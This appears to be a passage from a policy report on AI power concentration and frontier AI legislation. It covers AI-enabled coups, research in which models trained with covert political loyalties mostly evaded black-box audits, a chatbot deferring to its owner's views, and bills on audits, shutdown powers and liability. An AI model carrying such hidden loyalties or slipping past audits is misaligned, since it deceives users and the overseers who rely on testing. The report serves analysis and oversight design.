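Better alignment could increase the risk of a coup, because a plotter would hesitate to rely on AI systems that might not obey. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei calling AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. In a podcast interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in a few companies, "almost by accident".

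### Seizing power with obedient AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research nonprofit Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. One route is to replace the soldiers and officials who can now refuse orders with AI. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, 190 lawmakers got into parliament and voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

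Drones and software that put the president's orders above the law would not refuse an illegal order. Governments would probably be wary of such systems at first, but fear of a rival's army could push them to deploy the systems before the safeguards were ready.

A plotter could also use secret loyalties, which make a model covertly serve one person or group while appearing to work normally. A company's chief executive might have one trained into a model, or a foreign spy might add one. The loyalty could then spread to other systems, because AI models help train their successors and write software for customers, including armies. Years later, these systems could all serve the same person despite having passed every test.

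Finally, a small group could keep the best systems to itself. If AI sped up its own development, the leading project might get far ahead before outsiders knew. Its leaders would then have the equivalent of a vast staff of expert hackers, strategists and weapons designers, while courts and legislatures had only older models.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained open-weight models to be secretly loyal to one politician, encouraging extreme acts in the politician's favour but only in narrow circumstances. Audits without access to the models' internals mostly failed to detect the loyalty, even when the auditors knew which politician to look for. Checking the training data worked better. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show how well such a loyalty would survive in a frontier system.

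*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a frontier model in public use that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was xAI's Grok 4, which users found looking up Elon Musk's posts in July 2025. xAI said the model had done so on its own initiative, to match the company's views, so this is not evidence of a plot. But a widely used chatbot was deferring to its owner, and the public learned of it only because users happened to notice.

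### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower way for people to lose power, one that requires neither a plotter nor a rebellious AI. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on them. In the United States, pay for work makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to hire people and sell to them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects and avoid provoking them.

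If AI did the work better and more cheaply, this need for people would disappear. A company that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that did not, and a country with human soldiers would fear one that used machines. People might still vote and grow richer through welfare payments or shares, but their wishes would affect fewer decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford to live.

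The evidence comes partly from "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income instead of taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens. Norway is a hopeful exception because it remains a democracy despite its large oil income. But it was already a democracy when it found oil, which suggests that institutions need to be strong before the money arrives.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose influence as AI advances, for assuming that nothing interrupts AI progress. That is a large assumption, because voters could see unemployment rising for years and would still be able to elect someone who promised to stop it. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those voters and their governments. They also admit that nobody has a plausible concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

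### Rules, audits and shared access

To stop insiders from openly using AI to take power, Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude already requires it to refuse to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Publishing the rules lets outsiders compare them with the model's behaviour, but it does not stop a few employees from training a private version without the rules, so a company also has to control who can change or run its models.

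Audits are the main defence against secret loyalties. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that auditors need access to the training data as well as the finished model. METR has less access than that at Anthropic, where its staff cannot even see the model's architecture.

Sharing access would prevent one group from having the best AI to itself. Congress, the courts and government inspectors could use systems as capable as the president's, which would help them spot abuses hidden in millions of documents. They would also need some say in how officials vet those systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, warns that companies whose fortunes depend on a regulator learn to anticipate its preferences. If the executive branch alone judged which models were fit for government use, companies might make their models favour the president without being asked.

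Limits on military and police AI would make it harder to replace soldiers and police officers who might refuse orders. Armed forces could buy from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's AI would not affect every weapon, and the law could require many people to approve any use of force at home. The agreement Trump and Xi reportedly reached to keep humans involved in military decisions would not be enough, because a coup needs only a few loyal humans to give the orders.

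Companies can limit how their models are used, but governments can pressure them to drop those limits. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The ruling helps companies that refuse such uses, but the department can still buy from a competitor that allows them.

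### Anthropic's trust and founder vote

A company's share structure can limit what its investors and executives can do. Before going public in November, Anthropic disclosed a structure that divides control among three groups (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On most other matters, seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote through a single special share, and public shareholders hold the rest.

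Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can decide how to use the special share, since each has one vote. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share lapses after the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, so two founders could control it if exactly three remained.

The power of Anthropic's founders does not depend on their wealth. Figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* show that they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake and could give away 98% without losing their say in how the company is run.

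This protects Anthropic from investors who might want it to release models faster or spend less on safety. The trust also checks the founders, since it can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. But the public doesn't vote on the trustees. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power also exempts Anthropic from some Nasdaq rules, and the company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominations and governance committee.

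Formal power over a board may not be enough to control a company in a crisis. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and agreed to his return within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. If AI did most of a company's research, its staff would lose this leverage, whether they wanted to protect a chief executive or stop one.

### Sharing ownership and income

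Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to support people's incomes and pay for human involvement in important work. Plan A's citizen's dividend has a similar purpose. Such payments would keep people from becoming destitute, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments could also give the state more leverage over its citizens. Alaska has paid residents a share of its oil wealth since 1982, and in 2016 the governor roughly halved the payment during a budget crisis.

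People who owned shares in AI companies would be somewhat harder to cut off. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the company went public, those shares would be worth about $75 billion, or roughly $9 for each person in the world. The shares normally carry no votes, so even a much larger fund would spread income but not control.

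### One project or several

Safety rules are easier to enforce on one developer than on many, but someone who wants to seize power would also have only one developer to capture. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance of losing control of a dangerous system and a separate 10% chance of being captured by such a person. If there is only one developer, the overall chance of each outcome is also 10%.

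With five equal, independent developers, one accident could be enough for a disaster, and the risk of at least one rises to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). But a plotter who needed to control at least three of the five would have less than a 1% chance of succeeding. To bring the accident risk back to 10%, regulators would have to cut each developer's risk to about 2%.

Spreading AI development among several developers protects against a coup only while they have similar capabilities and can resist pressure from the same government. One developer might pull far ahead of the others, and a president could put pressure on all the American companies at once. Competition could also make each company more careless.

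Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examined a merger of all Western efforts to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work). A merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the race with China, which could merge its own projects in response. A bigger lead would leave more time to pause, but leaders who had created the project to beat China might refuse to pause. Government security would make models harder to steal, but rivals would also try harder to steal them.

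Forethought was more confident about how a single project would affect the distribution of power. Such a project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its wrongdoing, and it would work closely with the White House. Its charter could require openness and outside checks, but its leaders might ignore the charter once they were powerful enough. Competing companies have to keep selling their best models to survive, which spreads access without relying on leaders to keep their promises.

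Forethought tentatively concluded that a merger would probably do more harm than good. Whether that holds depends partly on whether governments can regulate competing companies, and on whether those companies also compete to be safer. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to give outside evaluators access, but no American law yet limits how fast either company may develop AI.

### A joint project of democracies

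An international project might combine central control of safety with some protection against a coup. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could reach superintelligence so quickly that it became a world government in practice. If only one country ran the project, a president with authoritarian ambitions might end up ruling everyone. If several democracies ran it together, the other members could resist a leader who tried to take control.

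Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its design on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more AI companies to develop AGI and ban other frontier training in their territory. Other countries that stopped frontier training would receive shares and cheap access to the models.

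The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to give the models or whether to release their weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any decision, but to pass a major one it would need at least five of the other eight founders to agree.

Technical measures would back up these rules. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The arrangement would be temporary, with a permanent one due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

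A government that wanted to seize the project would probably try to disable the switches on its own territory first. The other founders would need to notice in time and be willing to shut down the world's most valuable computers. Intelsat offers some encouragement, because the United States began with 61% of the votes and gave up its majority under the permanent agreement of 1973. But control of superintelligence might give a country the means to overpower its partners, which control of satellites did not.

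A joint project could slow down more easily than competing companies could, because its members would not be competing with each other. It would also be more bureaucratic and give spies more governments to infiltrate. China would probably stay outside, so the race with China could continue. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends internal auditors, a risk team separate from the managers, and a plan for responding to an internal power grab. These measures would help, though the auditors and risk team would still work for the organisation they were supposed to restrain.

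A joint project carries less risk of concentrating power than a national one if its members stay independent and the switches work. Having several companies develop AI may carry even less risk if they remain evenly matched. Forethought tentatively prefers the joint project, but says the concentration of power is one of its main reasons for hesitating.

### If nobody can control the AI

These plans assume that someone can control a superintelligence, as *AGI and World Government* explicitly does. MIRI's researchers think a superintelligence built soon would obey nobody. On that view, dividing the votes or the encryption keys would only change who helped decide to launch it. Spreading development across many companies would increase the risk, since every one of them would have to avoid building a misaligned system.

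Supporters of dispersed power can reply that control matters even before alignment is solved, because somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. A leader who expects to rule the world if an AI launch succeeds may accept a risk that everyone else would refuse. Checks also have to exist beforehand, since nobody could impose them on a group that already had overwhelming power.

The two dangers also overlap. Someone who used AI to stage a coup would remove the people who could keep that AI in check, so a human takeover could easily turn into an AI takeover. Some of the same research helps against both, because a method for detecting an AI's hidden loyalty to a politician might also detect a goal that nobody intended it to have.

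Protecting against loss of control requires a model that people can correct and switch off, while protecting against a coup requires one that disobeys some orders. A model could meet both requirements by refusing to take part in a coup but not resisting retraining. But the plotters could then retrain it to obey, unless the company had ensured that no small group could order retraining alone.

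## Which laws do safety advocates seek now, and what would each secure?

Companies can abandon promises to admit outside evaluators or divide control of their models, so safety advocates want laws. California and the European Union have laws on frontier AI in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, though its members put forward several serious bills in the second half of 2026. The laws in force mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, while some of the bills would let the government stop it.

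### Disclosure

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives companies less time to report an incident.

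The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

| Law | Threshold | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
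| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties began in August 2025, fines a year later |

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American compute threshold. The European threshold is a tenth as high, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

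Disclosure laws give outsiders evidence and let a state punish a company for breaking the rules in its own published framework. But the company writes those rules, and vague rules are easy to follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* still describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published frameworks.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have forbidden developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban.

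### Audits and government testing

An audit checks whether a company's account of itself is true. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July, would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. The bill would also require anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when releasing it and to tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.

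The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need a second kind of check. A verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would assess whether a developer's framework was itself good enough and report at least every six months. This would partly solve the problem of companies writing their own rules.

The bill counts risk reduction as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which leaves a lot to the assessor's judgment. An assessor who gave the benefits of superintelligence the value they have in Bostrom's simple model could approve a risk that MIRI would consider monstrous. A developer could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing to hire, admit or answer the verifier, but the bill sets no penalty for failing to make a recommended fix. Later regulations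 might add one.

Another weakness is that officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so the bill would fail to cover increasingly capable models as training became more efficient.

The verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. This would encourage organisations to take on the work, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them, but the main penalty for carelessness would then be losing their licence. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told AP (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

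The government could do the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests this might be faster and more independent while there are only about five frontier companies. It also warns that a testing requirement will be effective only if CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, has the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

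Much of the testing is currently voluntary. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Obernolte and Trahan, Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a June executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. After September's White House Accord, a White House body called the SI Force told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

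Under an earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, testing could lead to stronger regulation. A programme at the Department of Energy would examine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence and recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and notes that the recommendations could even include nationalisation. For someone who wants a halt, the test results would be useful mainly as evidence to persuade Congress.

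### Approval before release

A licensing law requires a company to show that its model is safe enough before releasing it. Without one, the government usually has to show that the model is dangerous, and may have only days to do so.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Under the bill, independent verification organisations would test advanced models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve each one before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares the bill with two other federal proposals and says it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law would make the practice harder for a later president to drop.

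Requiring approval before release could keep the public from getting a model that helps people make pathogens. It is especially valuable for open weights, which nobody can recall. It protects less against a model that a company uses only internally. For example, it would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during internal testing.

Two Democratic frameworks contain similar ideas but are not yet bills. Senator Maria Cantwell's would require independent audits before release and create a "red phone" to China for AI emergencies, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Representative Pramila Jayapal's, which aims to disperse power as much as to improve safety, would license AI companies as well as their models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an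 AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years. The company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would include representatives of workers and the public.

### Shutdown powers

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. After consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, the department could order a company to use that ability. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

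The act would probably not have applied to the incident that prompted it. It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The system must also have cost more than $100 million in computing to train and have earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A new system might be exempt for a while if regulators counted its revenue separately. A shutdown order is also useful only while the company controls every copy of the system.

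The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would go further, letting the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model, as well as its release, if the model presented an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, during which courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

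Anthropic gave members of Congress its own, weaker draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft has a similar threshold for harm, but the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and no other agency could suspend it. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) argues that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

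Part of that criticism also applies to the FRONTIER Act. In the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order is the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from improvised orders, but it would also leave the government with no alternative if the Commerce Secretary refused to act.

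### Limits on the speed of capability growth

The bills above deal with one model at a time, so a company could pass every check while improving its models faster than anyone could study them. The SAFE AI Act would address this. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it in November and a draft on 2 December.

Under the draft, CAISI could make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, such as compute. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. The draft comes closer than any other federal proposal to the law Amodei asked for on 30 November.

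CAISI would still need a reliable measure of capability, and Kaplan and Pachocki disagree about what that should be. Timing is a bigger problem. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the draft had become law the day it was published, they would not start until June 2028. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then, unless companies slow down.

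In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their summary defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, a much lower threshold than MIRI's. The ban would be stricter than MIRI's halt because it has no conditions for ending. But it would bind only companies under American law, so Chinese companies could catch up.

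### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its AI causes. Supporters who would rely mainly on it point out that officials would not have to predict which models are dangerous or decide how to make them safe. The developer knows its own systems best and would have a financial reason to use that knowledge.

American law already lets people sue a careless company, but they usually have to prove that it was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. That can be difficult when an AI agent did something nobody intended. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, so a victim like Hugging Face would probably have a much easier case. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a separate House draft would also make it easier to sue developers.

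Others see liability only as a supplement, because a company cannot pay more than it has and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. If a company worth $1.5 trillion takes a risk that could cause $15 trillion in damage, it can lose at most a tenth of that amount, so it has much too little reason to be careful.

As a partial solution, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that courts award extra damages after a small accident that could have been far worse. If an accident had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming that $15 trillion disaster, the extra award would be $15 billion. This would give the company a reason to prevent the disaster, but judges would have to estimate the probability of something that has never occurred, and the company might appeal for years.

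Liability could also strengthen other laws, since a company that ignored an auditor's warning would be in a weak position in court. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the backstop that gives other duties consequences, but says the hardest part is still turning the principle into a workable legal standard.

### The federal proposals compared

| Proposal | Regulator | Main powers | Effect on state law | Sponsors | Status |
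|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Safety frameworks, incident reports, voluntary testing | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | June draft, since split into separate bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | New under secretary at Commerce | Audits, licensed verifiers, emergency orders | Overrides laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Introduced; no House vote |
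| FRONTIER Act, revised | New regulator at Commerce | Independent verification and power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Overrides only weaker laws | Trahan (D) | Summary published on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Required shutdown ability, emergency orders | Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | In committee |
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Embedded evaluators, safety standards, limits on growth, liability | Lets states go further | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Discussion draft |
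| MONITOR Act | New regulator at Commerce | Approval before release | Lets states go further | Schiff (D) | Introduced on 3 December |

### The preemption bargain

Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. AI companies want it because they could then follow one set of rules instead of as many as fifty. Republican Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, argued that differing state laws would make the United States fall behind China. Safety advocates might accept preemption in return for a federal law stronger than the state laws they would lose.

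In 2025 the industry's allies tried to block state AI laws and offered almost nothing in return. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, in the annual defence bill, also failed. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House also pressured states directly. In February 2026 it called a Utah bill on frontier AI "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

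In June, the draft Great American AI Act proposed a three-year ban on state regulation of how companies develop models. States would keep their laws on how people use AI and their general consumer protection and privacy laws. In return, large developers would have to meet federal safety duties, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that CAISI would get permanent legal status and $100 million a year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) adds that the draft would have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

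Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so much state law. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the trade union federation AFL-CIO and the campaign group Public Citizen criticised the preemption clause, while two technology industry associations supported the draft. In the same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would use the clause in court to strike down state measures.

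July's FRONTIER Act narrowed preemption to state laws on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, and left general laws and child-protection laws in place. But the preemption had no expiry date, so states would have lost their powers in those three areas until Congress changed the law.

The terms then shifted sharply in the advocates' favour. Trahan's November revision would keep any state law that protects people better than the federal one, making federal law a floor. The SAFE draft and the MONITOR Act would also leave stronger state laws in place. A floor gives industry much less, since California could still add its own requirements, and the bills may lose Republican support as a result. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision.

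The midterm elections strengthened the advocates' position. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has encouraged companies to police themselves, so advocates may still have to offer some preemption to get his signature. Democrats also won full control of six more state governments, which could pass stricter laws.

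### What the laws could do for each end state

Of the laws in the first table, only the EU's gives a regulator clear power to take a dangerous model off the market. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, though the developer could still use it outside Europe. SB 53 lets California fine a company for hiding a risk or breaking its own framework, but it doesn't let the state ban a model that the company has honestly described as dangerous.

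Supporters of a halt would gain most from shutdown powers and a ban on superintelligence, though no American law could make the halt global. Emergency orders could provide some of the legal powers needed for an Off Switch, but those in the FRONTIER Act suit a short crisis. To sustain the 20-year halt that ControlAI wants, the Commerce Secretary would have to renew an order about 80 times and find an imminent danger each time.

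The SAFE draft's limits on growth are closer to a slow, shared path, and could be the domestic first step that Kokotajlo now favours. Embedded evaluators could provide evidence that American companies were complying. But China would have little reason to trust evaluators who worked for the US government, so an agreement between the two countries would still need inspections.

People who want their country to lead in AI would find the requirements to protect models from theft most useful. They have more reason to oppose mandatory approvals and limits on the speed of AI development, because these would not bind Chinese developers.

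Incident reports and early testing support resilience by warning hospitals, banks and software owners about new dangers. The reports would be more useful if regulators shared them quickly, but under the FRONTIER Act, the government would send Congress only a yearly summary of incidents, with the companies' names removed.

Audits and whistleblower protections can help disperse power by exposing a model's secret loyalty or an executive's private use of a model. Emergency powers could concentrate it. The president can dismiss the Commerce Secretary, so a president might press the Secretary for an order against a company that had refused a military request, as Anthropic did. The FRONTIER Act would require the Secretary to notify Congress within three days, but the company might have to wait weeks for a court to consider whether the evidence justified the order.

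## Why do people who fear the same harms disagree on priorities?

Two people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity can still want different laws. Sometimes they disagree about a factual question that their positions depend on, such as whether China would keep to a treaty, and better evidence could change one of their minds. In other cases they agree on the facts but not on tactics, such as whether to accept a modest law now or hold out for a stronger one.

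### How hard is alignment?

If alignment is too hard for any company to solve during a race, a halt makes the most sense. If a year or two of extra work would be enough, pacing or a slow, shared path could allow time for it while giving up much less than a halt would. If alignment turns out to be easy, the main danger comes from the people who command obedient AI systems, so dispersing power should come first.

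Nobody can measure how hard alignment is, so people often argue about the overall chance of catastrophe instead. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Musk's estimate comes from the New York Times, and the others in the table come from New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*.

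| Who | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone within a decade | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | AI wipes out humanity within 30 years, without strong regulation | 10% |
| Dario Amodei | AI goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% |
| Elon Musk | AI "going bad" | 10–20% |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years | 5% |

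These estimates cover different events and periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's figure would mean at least 1% a year and the researchers' median about 0.05%, a 20-fold difference.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Their answers depended on the wording. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that people had been unable to control advanced AI, even though this is only one way AI could cause extinction. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so many researchers probably had no settled estimate.

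Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and is not clearly on track to. This statement may be more useful than his percentage because he knows the company's research well and has little reason to understate its progress.

### How soon and how fast?

Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, while the AI Futures Project puts the chance of something similar before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The definitions differ slightly, and the survey predates most of the progress that led forecasters to shorten their timelines.

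Someone who believes the later date has time to develop chip monitoring and negotiate a treaty, while someone who believes the earlier one needs measures that could start immediately, even crude ones, such as company commitments or emergency orders.

Priorities also depend on how quickly people expect AI to change the world. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who now works at OpenAI, thinks superintelligence is likely within 20 years. But he expects AI to take decades to spread through factories and infrastructure. That would leave time to learn from accidents, which favours resilience with light regulation. If automated research instead produced superintelligence within months, governments would need limits in place beforehand.

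### Can governments act competently?

In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball doubts that a government could run frontier AI development or license it well. A national project might be unable to employ foreign researchers, who make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading companies. A licensing body would have to understand every risk of a general-purpose technology while facing lobbying from both the industry and its opponents. Ball doesn't want to leave companies alone either, and would have private organisations do much of the work of checking the companies' safety claims.

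The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic is some evidence for his view. The department could have found another supplier, but it chose to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Mounk says in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI* that this label is usually for companies like Huawei that the Chinese state effectively controls.

Someone who came to trust officials more would have reason to support licensing or a public project. Losing that trust might lead them to prefer liability and independent auditors. It could also lead them to prefer a ban, because enforcing a fixed limit on training compute takes much less judgement than deciding whether each new model is safe.

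### Would China reciprocate?

If China is willing to match American restraint and accept inspections, a treaty could secure a halt or a shared slowdown. If not, the United States could slow down only as far as its lead allows, and export controls or deterrence would become more attractive. House Speaker Mike Johnson fears that China would not match American restraint. According to The New York Times, he said in September that the House should not rush to pass rules that could give China an edge.

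There is little evidence about whether China would accept a mutual limit on frontier AI. It has agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but the United States has not publicly proposed such a limit to it. The case for keeping a US lead would be stronger if China refused a limit and weaker if it offered to admit inspectors.

### The full goal or what can pass now?

In June, several prominent safety groups rejected the draft Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in return for overriding some state laws. One of the groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Lori Trahan, who had helped write the draft, including one that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

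In *The Flood*, Leicht gives two reasons for this decision. The groups believed growing public concern would get them a better deal later. They also had allies, including unions and child-safety groups, who would never trade away state laws for narrow rules on frontier AI. Leicht, who writes about AI policy and liked the draft, worries that politicians will now expect attack ads if they propose anything new on AI safety.

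Trahan's November revision improved the terms, but Congress still has not passed a law. The delay did little harm if superintelligence is decades away, but it may have done a great deal of harm if superintelligence is two years away. This dispute over tactics therefore depends partly on the disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive.

Advocates face a similar choice over whether to ask for a halt. PauseAI US campaigns for a treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to continue. In *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, formerly of the UK's AI Security Institute, tells Shapira she would rather build a "speed dial" than a pause button. A modest request is more likely to succeed, but legislators who grant it may feel they have dealt with the problem. Asking for a halt makes the aim clear and can make smaller limits look moderate, but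 advocates may get fewer meetings.

### The public or officials?

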